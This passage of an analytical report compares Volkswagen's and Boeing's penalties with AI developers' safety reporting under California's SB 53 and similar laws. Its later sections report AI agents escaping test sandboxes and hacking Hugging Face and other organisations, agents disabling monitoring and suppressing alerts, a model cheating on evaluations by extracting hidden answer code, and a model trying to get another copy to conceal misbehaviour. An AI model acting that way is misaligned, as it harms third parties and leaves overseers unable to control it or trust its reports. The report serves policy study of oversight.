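| Settlement over the 2.0-litre cars | $14.7 billion |
| Settlement over the 3.0-litre cars | $1 billion |
| **Total** | **$20.0 billion** |

The last two settlements dealt with the cars on the road and the harm from their pollution, and included nearly $3 billion for environmental projects. Volkswagen also accepted three years' probation and an independent monitor for at least three years. A separate civil settlement required it to test its cars on the road with portable instruments like those used to expose it.

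### What happened to Volkswagen's managers

A US grand jury indicted six Volkswagen executives and employees in January 2017. The FBI had arrested one of them, Oliver Schmidt, in Miami that month, and the Justice Department believed the other five were in Germany. Schmidt and the engineer James Liang pleaded guilty. Courts in the US and Germany have since sentenced former employees to prison, and some have already served their sentences, according to the news agency report *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* of November 2026.

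In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers of fraud after almost four years of hearings. Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten's *Urteile im VW-Skandal* reports that a former head of diesel engine development received four and a half years in prison, and a former head of drive electronics two years and seven months. A former development director received a suspended sentence of one year and three months, and a department head also avoided prison. The court heard roughly 150 witnesses, but their accounts conflicted. Engineers said they had warned their superiors, but the superiors said nobody had ever mentioned anything illegal. The verdicts are under appeal.

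The most senior person with a final conviction is Rupert Stadler, Audi's former chief executive. He received a suspended sentence of one year and nine months and had to pay €1.1 million, according to cash.ch's *Dritter Prozess im VW-Dieselskandal mit fünf Angeklagten*.

Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief executive until 2015, faces charges of fraud and market manipulation and denies criminal responsibility. The Braunschweig court halted his trial in October 2024 after he had an accident at home, Fortune (2024) reported. In July 2025 it provisionally ended the proceedings because of a health problem it called a "temporary impediment", according to The Week's *German court suspends diesel scandal trial of former Volkswagen CEO Winterkorn* (2025). The case was still on hold in November 2026, with no date for resuming it. A court may never decide whether Winterkorn knew about the defeat device,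 which is the largest open question about responsibility at Volkswagen.

Another trial, of six former managers and employees, opened in Braunschweig on 24 November 2026. The court has scheduled more than 150 hearings. The last is set for December 2028, more than 22 years after the earliest alleged conduct.

### Boeing's case from 2021 to 2026

Prosecutors charged Boeing in January 2021 with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States and filed the deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) the same day. In February 2020, a Justice Department official had told a lawyer for some of the victims' families, on the FBI's advice, that there was no criminal investigation into the Ethiopian Airlines crash. The families therefore had no chance to comment on the deal before it was signed.

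In October 2022 Judge Reed O'Connor ruled that the conspiracy had directly harmed the people who died. This made their relatives crime victims with a legal right to confer with prosecutors. He found that the department had violated that right, but later concluded that he could not offer a remedy. The Fifth Circuit, the regional appeals court, agreed in December 2023 that he could not rewrite the DPA. It told the families that their request was premature because the judge could still protect their rights later in the case.

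The door plug blew out of the Alaska Airlines aircraft on 5 January 2024, two days before the DPA was due to expire. In May the Justice Department found that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to "design, implement, and enforce" a programme to prevent and detect fraud (*United States v. The Boeing Company*). Boeing agreed in July to plead guilty, but O'Connor, the judge most critical of the company, rejected the plea agreement in December as contrary to the public interest. His decision ended Boeing's only commitment to accept a conviction.

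After a change of administration, the department stopped insisting on a guilty plea and signed an NPA on 29 May 2025. Newsmax (2026) gives its terms:

- a new fine of $243.6 million
- $444.5 million for the victims' families
- $455 million for Boeing's own compliance, safety and quality programmes

O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. He wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public". But he held that a judge could not refuse a dismissal merely because he disagreed with prosecutors about the public interest.

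Prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit Boeing, which would then escape any further punishment. The risk was real, since a jury had already acquitted Mark Forkner. But the case against Boeing was stronger, because the company had admitted to a statement of facts in 2021. By signing the non-prosecution agreement, prosecutors gave up a conviction in exchange for a guaranteed $1.1 billion.

The families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, objected that the department had signed a binding promise not to prosecute before asking the judge to dismiss the charge, without telling the families beforehand. He wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* that prosecutors had never done this in the more than 70 years the rule on dismissals has existed. Cassell represented 31 of the families at the appeal hearing, but Boeing's lawyer said there that more than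 60 others supported the deal, according to Yamat's *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*.

The Fifth Circuit ruled against the 31 families in March 2026. It held that a video call in May 2025 had satisfied their right to confer about the NPA, and that their challenge to the DPA was moot because Boeing's breach had released the department from that agreement. Cassell called this a bait-and-switch, and the sequence supports him, since the court had told the families in 2023 that they were too early. The law firm Quinn Emanuel noted that the ruling also left unsettled whether a court can ever set aside a DPA or NPA.

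In April the families asked the full court to close what they called a "mootness" loophole (Chiem, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*, 2026). In May the court refused to rehear the case, saying it had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal (Curley, 2026). There are no reports of a petition to the Supreme Court. AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* describes the criminal case as over.

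### Were the penalties large enough to deter?

A company that weighs cheating purely as a business decision will compare the gain with the sanction it would face if caught. Cheating stops paying when:

*chance of being caught > gain ÷ sanction*

Volkswagen's gain is unknown, so the table uses an assumed $3,000 a car. For Boeing it uses $200 million, the discount that Southwest Airlines could have claimed if pilots had needed simulator training. Boeing's full total includes the 2025 terms and a $500 million victims' fund from 2021, but not the 2021 fine and payments to airlines.

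| | Volkswagen, per car | Boeing, in total |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed gain | $3,000 | $200 million |
| Fines and civil penalties | $7,300 | $244 million |
| Chance of being caught needed to deter | 41% | 82% |
| All sums, including settlements | $33,900 | $1,643 million |
| Chance of being caught needed to deter | 9% | 12% |

Dyck and colleagues estimated that about a third of accounting misconduct comes to light. If the same chance of detection applied here, the full sums would have deterred both companies, but the fines alone would have deterred neither. The result for Volkswagen's fines depends on the assumed gain, because at $2,000 a car the chance of detection needed for deterrence falls to 27%. The result for Boeing's fine is more robust. The chance needed is still 41% if the fine is doubled to allow for the one in 2021, and Southwest was only one of the airlines that wanted to avoid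 simulator training.

Most of the deterrence therefore came from money for customers, victims and repairs. If a false report harmed no identifiable person, the penalty would be mostly the fine. Boeing's broken angle-of-attack alert could easily have been such a case if no aircraft had crashed.

The calculation also uses penalties that nobody could have known in advance. When Volkswagen's supervisors approved the software in 2006, the small penalties of 1998 and 2005 gave them little reason to expect such large ones. By May 2014, Schmidt's risk analysis put the maximum fine at $37,500 a car, close to what the scandal eventually cost in total. Volkswagen had already sold most of the cars by then, so the prospect of a huge fine gave it a reason to keep the secret, and it went on lying for another sixteen months. A severe penalty probably deters best before the first false report, and after that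 a regulator needs to offer a substantial discount for confessing.

### Speed, and who pays

Volkswagen agreed to its criminal and civil penalties 16 months after the EPA accused it. Boeing was not much slower to sign its DPA, 22 months after the second crash, but the case then continued for almost five more years. More than seven years after that crash, payments from the 2025 fund were only about to begin.

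The delay is far worse for individuals. The managers who approved a defeat device in 2006 could expect to be promoted or retired before any court heard the case. German prosecutors allege that defendants in one current trial sought high company profits to increase their own salaries and bonuses. If so, Volkswagen's shareholders paid most of the penalty for conduct that made those managers richer. Prison sentences correct this imbalance better than any corporate fine. Some Volkswagen managers did receive them, though the heaviest Braunschweig sentences may change on appeal.

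No Boeing manager has been convicted of a crime over MCAS. A Delaware court dismissed a suit seeking to hold current and former directors and officers responsible for the safety failures leading up to the door plug accident, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*.

Civil juries can impose much larger sums for each death than the criminal agreements did. The two victim funds total $944.5 million, or about $2.7 million for each of the 346 people killed. An Illinois jury awarded $29 million to the family of one victim, a United Nations engineer, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. The company also pays these awards, so they do little to change the incentives of the people who withheld the information.

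### The January 2026 order on emissions tampering

On 21 January 2026 Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche ordered federal prosecutors to stop bringing certain emissions cases and drop those already pending. The Justice Department said it would no longer pursue criminal charges under the Clean Air Act over "tampering with onboard diagnostic devices in motor vehicles", as quoted by Guillén (2026) in *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions ‘defeat devices’*. This was narrower than some headlines, which suggested that cheating on emissions was no longer a crime.

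An onboard diagnostic system monitors a car's emission controls and turns on the "check engine" light. The cases mostly involved companies and mechanics who sold or installed products to disable the controls on vehicles that customers already owned. The order affected more than a dozen pending cases and more than 20 investigations, according to CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating*.

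| The order ends | The order leaves in place |
|---|---|
| Criminal charges under the Clean Air Act for tampering with onboard diagnostics | Civil penalties for the same conduct |
| Pending prosecutions on those charges | Charges under other criminal laws, such as smuggling |
| | State laws against tampering |

The legal argument for the order is that the Act makes it a crime to tamper with a monitoring device that the law requires, and that onboard diagnostics are not such a device. Defence lawyers had made the same argument in the appeal of Tracy Coiteux, who was convicted at trial. Arnold & Porter (2025) pointed out that the government had treated aftermarket tampering as a civil offence for nearly three decades. Career lawyers at the EPA disagreed with the argument, according to CBS News, but the appeals court never ruled on it. The department moved to dismiss the Coiteux case on the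 day of the order, and the court dismissed it on 2 March, according to the docket in NACDL's *United States v Coiteux et al*.

Volkswagen was convicted for lying to regulators, obstructing justice and making false import declarations. The announcement would not stop prosecutors from charging a carmaker with any of these today. It is somewhat unclear how the EPA will apply the policy, because the agency's head of enforcement described it to staff more broadly, as covering tampering with emissions control software.

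The loss of criminal enforcement affects few cases. From 2020 to 2023 the EPA completed 189 cases over aftermarket defeat devices, 17 of them criminal, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026). A future administration could also prosecute violations committed now, since the limitation period is five years. But in 2020 the EPA estimated that owners had removed the emissions controls from about 550,000 diesel pickups over a decade, nearly as many vehicles as Volkswagen sold with defeat devices in America.

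The government has also softened penalties already imposed. In November 2025 President Trump pardoned a mechanic convicted of disabling emission controls, and he has since pardoned others, according to Arnold & Porter's *Freedom to Fix* (2026). In March 2026 a court ended an aftermarket parts company's probation early and cancelled its unpaid fines, according to the company's lawyers at Sidley. Even a large fine will deter a company less if it expects such relief.

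### Did either company behave differently afterwards?

The penalties above were large, but their size does not show how the companies behaved afterward. For Volkswagen, the most useful change was the requirement to test cars on the road, which makes the old method of cheating harder to repeat whether or not the company has become more honest.

There is little evidence on whether penalties make Volkswagen more honest, and it is not encouraging. For weeks after the scandal broke, Audi kept denying that its larger engine had an illegal device, even though the threat of enormous penalties was obvious. In Braunschweig, more than 30 people are under investigation for allegedly giving false testimony at the diesel hearings. They may be innocent, and their testimony concerns old events, so the investigation is weak evidence of how Volkswagen now reports to regulators.

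There is direct evidence that Boeing's 2021 agreement did not achieve what it required. The department found that Boeing had not built an adequate programme against fraud in more than three years, even though it could still be prosecuted on the suspended charge. The department did not allege in that finding that Boeing had deceived the FAA again. But in 2025 the FAA proposed new fines over pressure on Boeing's ODA unit from around the time the agreement was due to expire.

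The eight-month comparison that led the FAA to restore Boeing's authority over finished aircraft in July 2026 is more encouraging. The fines might have contributed to that result, but so might the FAA's earlier decision to take the authority away, which gave Boeing a constant reason to improve until it got the authority back.

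## What AI developers report and how accurate it has been

Since January 2026, California has required companies that build the most powerful AI models to report on their own safety, much as carmakers report on their own emissions. Similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027. Outsiders have had little chance to check the reports, because they are new and some are confidential. The best evidence so far of how accurately developers report comes from the summer of 2026, when AI models broke out of several developers' tests and entered other organisations' computers.

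### What California's law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that train a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" ones, with annual revenue above $500 million. A large frontier developer must do the following:

- **Framework:** publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it.
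- **Model reports:** when releasing a new model, publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part.
- **Internal use:** send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses.
- **Incidents:** report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

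A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps to make weapons such as biological ones, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

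The framework differs from an emissions limit because the developer writes it. The developer decides which capabilities count as dangerous and what to do about them, and the state can penalise it for breaking its own rules. But the developer can change a rule it finds inconvenient, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### The ban on false statements

SB 53 bans frontier developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban could apply to a blog post or an interview, because it isn't limited to official reports.

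The ban exempts a statement only if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. An executive could therefore put the company in breach by sincerely but carelessly assuring the public that a test was secure.

A reader of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, objected that the ban encourages companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. The concern is fair for interviews and blog posts, where companies can legally stay silent. It applies less to model reports, which large developers must publish, though a nervous company could keep its summaries short and vague.

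The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. The EPA could threaten Volkswagen with $37,500 for each of half a million cars, but a false statement about an AI model has no obvious unit by which to multiply a fine. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so it sets no fine for smaller ones that break the ban.

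Unlike the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires executives to certify company accounts personally, SB 53 does not require any executive to certify the reports. It also lacks a regular check on whether the reports are true. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but the California Legislature removed that requirement.

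SB 53 protects whistleblowers who work on the risk of critical incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a violation to the authorities, and they can sue if it does. But the law offers them no reward, and rewards seemed to matter more than legal protection in Dyck and colleagues' study of corporate fraud.

### The other laws and proposals

The state laws are similar enough that law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard. Illinois's SB 315 adds the main new check, an annual audit by an independent third party.

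| Law or proposal | Status | Who receives incident reports, and when | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | None required |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | The state, within 72 hours | No audit required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | The state emergency agency and attorney general, within 72 hours | Annual audit by a firm the developer hires |
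| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 | The European Commission's AI Office, without undue delay | The Commission can evaluate a model itself |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill, in committee in September 2026 | Would require reports | Would require independent review |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | No legal duty | Promises outside auditors |

New York's attorney general will be able to sue over false statements as well as missing reports. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Governor Kathy Hochul's December 2025 announcement of the law.

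The EU's AI Act requires most makers of general-purpose models on the European market to keep technical documents that the AI Office can demand. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose "systemic risk" under the Act. Makers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a company that gives it misleading information in response to a request up to 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the fine could be $600 million, a much stronger deterrent than California's $1 million penalty.

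The FRONTIER Act would replace the state laws with national rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced it in July 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In September it was waiting for a hearing in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which Obernolte hoped to get in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Meanwhile, the federal government relies on cooperation. An executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary vetting of advanced models (Buchanan, *AI Legislative Status*). In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, which NDTV Profit described as legally unenforceable.

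### What they must report about internal AI research

Developers often use a model for months before releasing it, including to help build the next one. California requires a developer to publish a model report only when it makes the model available to outsiders, so the public gets little information about this earlier use or about models that a developer uses only for its own research.

Two other duties in SB 53 do cover internal research. The company must explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of these risks.

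The summaries are a weak check. The law exempts them from public records requests, and it directs the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports but does not require it to review the summaries. The office's annual public report, due from January 2027, need only cover the incidents. The law does not specifically require a developer to report how much of its research is done by AI systems, which developers currently measure for themselves.

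Illinois will require similar internal-use summaries, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The state's audits should eventually make these summaries more useful, because the frameworks must cover internal use and auditors will check whether companies comply. The EU's law mainly covers models that companies place on the market, and it exempts research and testing before then. It is unclear how far the law applies to models that companies never release.

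### Who discovered the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models in an environment meant to be isolated. Software agents running on the models escaped to the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

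OpenAI's technical report and press coverage give this sequence:

- **11–13 July:** The agents attacked Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack.
- **20 July:** OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announced this publicly.

OpenAI deserves credit for announcing the incident within a day of working out what had happened. Volkswagen took eighteen months to admit what its engineers already knew. But OpenAI took a week to find out, which delayed the announcement, and it says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

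This is also strong evidence that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate, whatever the company believed at the time. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. The complaint's introduction doesn't specify which. If staff saw the signs and the company kept assuring the public that it had the tests under control, those assurances were dishonest. If nobody saw them, the assurances could have been an honest error, though perhaps not a reasonable one.

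The problem may be common across the industry. Evaluation groups such as the nonprofit METR have testified to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

### Did the law require a report?

California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

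1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to the numerical values that make up a trained model, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

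Nobody has reported any deaths or injuries from the attack, or damage anywhere near $1 billion, so it does not fit the first three. The fourth is more debatable. The agents certainly got around OpenAI's controls, but the law also requires deception aimed at the developer and a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The state's reading is therefore defensible, but it is odd that a law written partly to warn officials about AI hacking and loss of control did not require a report when hundreds of agents escaped and hacked another company.

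A later discovery at OpenAI comes closer to the fourth definition. In October the company reported that agents it was using internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to the Associated Press. If an agent did this deceptively during ordinary work and materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, OpenAI had to tell the state within 15 days. The public can't check whether OpenAI filed such a report, because the law keeps individual incident reports out of public records. The annual report will combine the incidents and omit company names.

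### Other breaches in 2026

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, its competitor Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three outside organisations during tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the breaches dated back to April and that a malicious software package made by one model had run on 15 systems. Anthropic volunteered this information, which SB 53 probably did not require because the breaches did not involve deaths, injuries or enormous losses. The timing suggests that OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic either to look for such breaches or to disclose ones it already knew about. Only Anthropic's own records could show which of these explains the delay.

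Models from Google and Meta also entered other companies' systems during tests, according to the news agency AWP's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken*. As with Anthropic, how candid the companies were depends mainly on how soon they disclosed a breach after discovering it. SB 53 sets no deadline for disclosing incidents below its threshold.

California's complaint alleges further cases in which OpenAI's agents accessed or attacked databases of widely used code, public information websites, and foreign government databases of sensitive health information. It also alleges that agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI. The complaint credits the discoveries to "OpenAI and third parties", so outsiders again discovered at least some of these cases.

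It also reports that OpenAI told the attorney general it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face "only one of 80 known incidents". Some of the 80 may have been minor lapses that harmed nobody, although his wording could suggest 80 comparable attacks.

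Other officials have also described the events loosely. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, says that OpenAI "released" the model that attacked Hugging Face, but the agents had escaped from a research environment. Officials who depend on companies' accounts of complicated events will easily make such mistakes.

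### California's case against OpenAI

Bonta opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI in September 2026. On 16 November he sued the company, alleging that it had repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while breaking its own internal policies and continuing tests despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate.

These allegations resemble the conduct that SB 53 prohibits, but the caption of the complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws instead. Those older laws may give the state more power. According to the Associated Press, Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Complying with such an order could cost OpenAI far more than SB 53's penalties.

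The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. It alleges that the company answered the state's subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Bonta's office said it did not know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

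OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit singled out the company over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. He said OpenAI had worked constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. It had also published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, and notified the affected organisations, according to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

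No court has yet tested either side's account. OpenAI gave the state the figure of more than 80, so it evidently did not withhold everything. But a count is much less useful than an explanation of each case, and if the complaint is accurate, OpenAI has not given the state enough detail to tell minor lapses from serious ones. California has at least been less patient with OpenAI than CARB was with Volkswagen, suing within two months of its September subpoena.

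The outside investigation counts in OpenAI's favour, because a company that only wanted to protect its reputation would hardly have welcomed such embarrassing findings. The findings METR published in August included more than 70,000 messages and files exchanged among about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents, about 700 of which had joined the attack. OpenAI has also continued to publish bad news about its models, such as the October report on agents that could disable monitoring. Still, outsiders investigating one known attack can't establish whether the company has disclosed the others.

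### Proposals for better checks

In August, OpenAI proposed amending SB 53 to require developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The amendment would cover what happened at Hugging Face. But a company required to monitor its models would not necessarily have to report what it finds, so the state would also need to widen the definition of a reportable incident.

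Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies in September to recommend by 16 November how to do that. He also asked for proposals for outside evaluators at AI companies and independent verification of the companies' frameworks, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Two years earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required outside safety audits. ANI reported that Anthropic and OpenAI each promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

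Finding people who are both qualified and independent may be difficult. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating AI models and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Since working on the report, one of its 13 writers has joined the state office that receives developers' reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

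Illinois will be the first state to test mandatory audits. Its law requires developers to "retain" the auditor, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Skadden. The auditors will therefore depend on their clients for work, as Andersen did. They will check whether a developer complied with the law and with its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could follow it and pass.

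## What the three cases predict for AI developers' reports

The failures at Volkswagen, Boeing and Enron suggest an argument about the reports that AI developers now make:

1. The old failures came from the reporting company's position. It controlled the evidence, gained from a favourable result and did not expect anyone to catch it.
2. AI developers are in the same position.
3. The checks that exposed the old failures are weaker for AI.
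4. We should therefore expect similar failures in AI developers' reports.

All three premises are partly true. They support a modest version of the conclusion, that developers' reports will be wrong more often without independent checks than with them. They do not show that any particular report is false.

### Did the companies' position cause the old failures?

Incentives largely explain the failure at Volkswagen, which wanted to sell diesels, controlled the engine software and had little reason to expect road tests. They also largely explain the failure at WorldCom, whose auditors never saw the ledger. They explain Boeing's failure less well, because ignorance also contributed to it.

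Volkswagen, Boeing and Enron appear here because they failed, so they can show how reports go wrong but not how often. Most companies that write their own accounts and pay their own auditors are probably honest. The estimate by Dyck and colleagues, which allows for undetected fraud, implies that about nine in ten large companies were not committing securities fraud in an average year.

The Gujarat pollution experiment largely avoids this problem, because the researchers chose at random which factories lost control of their auditors. Raji and colleagues looked at successful audit systems as well as failed ones, and concluded that much depends on who selects and pays the auditor, what the auditor can see, and whether anyone publishes the results. A company's position therefore affects the odds of a false report but doesn't make one inevitable.

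### Are AI developers in the same position?

Developers control the evidence about their own research. Anthropic acknowledged in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. Measuring the speedup takes evidence from inside the companies.

They also have a great deal to gain. In November 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in what could be the largest such sale ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But while a carmaker always wants a low emissions figure, an AI developer may want different figures for different readers, because highly automated research could attract investors and alarm regulators. We therefore can't infer from the company's interests alone whether an inaccurate figure will be too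 high or too low.

It is harder to judge whether developers expect to get away with misreporting. California's fines are small, and outsiders can't see most internal research. But after the hacking incidents of 2026, no developer can assume that outsiders aren't paying attention.

### What outsiders can test

The West Virginia researchers could rent a Volkswagen without asking the company. Outsiders can test a released AI model even more easily, since they need only an account. But they cannot obtain an unreleased model, and developers use unreleased models for much of their own research.

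METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, shows how much this can matter. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The system card for Haiku 5.5, the technical report that Anthropic published with that model, had put the figure at 1.7. METR's estimate was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. The company had finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

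Someone who tested only the public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considered that a valid claim until the data on unreleased models appeared.

In one respect, though, AI developers have allowed more scrutiny than Volkswagen did before its scandal. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning they write out before answering). METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had not removed anything important to its conclusions.

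These developers took part by choice. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use their private information. They propose four levels of assurance, the lowest of which they equate with the best current practice. In their scheme, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and they do not think the top two levels are feasible yet. Several of the contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they have some interest in recommending more audits, but their account fits the terms under which METR has worked.

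Checks are therefore weaker for unreleased AI models and internal research, but probably not for models that anyone can use.

### Can a report be false if nobody agrees on the measure?

A developer might object that "false" hardly applies to reports on AI. A car's exhaust contains a definite amount of NOx, but a model's measured ability depends on which tasks the tester chooses and how the tester scores them.

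METR (2026) ran into this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts:

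| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model solves three of ten long tasks honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. If the tester discards the five tasks on which the model cheated, the rate is three out of five, or 60%.

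METR published all three estimates and did not consider any of them robust. A developer could have published just one. The lowest would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* noted. Either figure, published alone, would be an accurate result of its method but badly misleading.

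The objection therefore changes the kind of failure we should expect. Enron's estimates of what ten-year gas contracts were worth were also hard to call false, but they could still mislead investors. And some statements about AI are either true or false, such as those about whether a developer ran a test, which models the test covered, and whether the developer left out a bad result.

Unsettled measures also make outside evaluators more dependent on the company. METR could not trust its own measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI that can improve itself. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed the model below even the less severe "High" threshold. METR's conclusion may well be right, but it rests partly on the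 developer's figures.

### What voluntary disclosures tell us

Developers have also disclosed damaging facts without waiting for a regulator to find them, whereas Volkswagen's engineers made no comparable disclosure to CARB in 2014. OpenAI told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found this reassuring about OpenAI's ability to catch more serious problems.

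This is good evidence against expecting AI developers to lie routinely. It is weaker evidence against expecting omissions, because a company can be candid about many things and still leave out something important. In 2007, Volkswagen's engineers briefed regulators in detail on their emission controls but did not mention the defeat device.

Candour has also harmed AI developers less than it would have harmed Volkswagen, which needed a certificate before it could sell a car. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may change that. If other developers decide that OpenAI's disclosures helped the state build its case, they may volunteer less information. A better test of their honesty will come when telling the truth would delay an important model or hurt a share sale.

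### Five predictions

The table gives five ways in which developers' reports are likely to fail, with the evidence that would count for or against each prediction.

| Prediction | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
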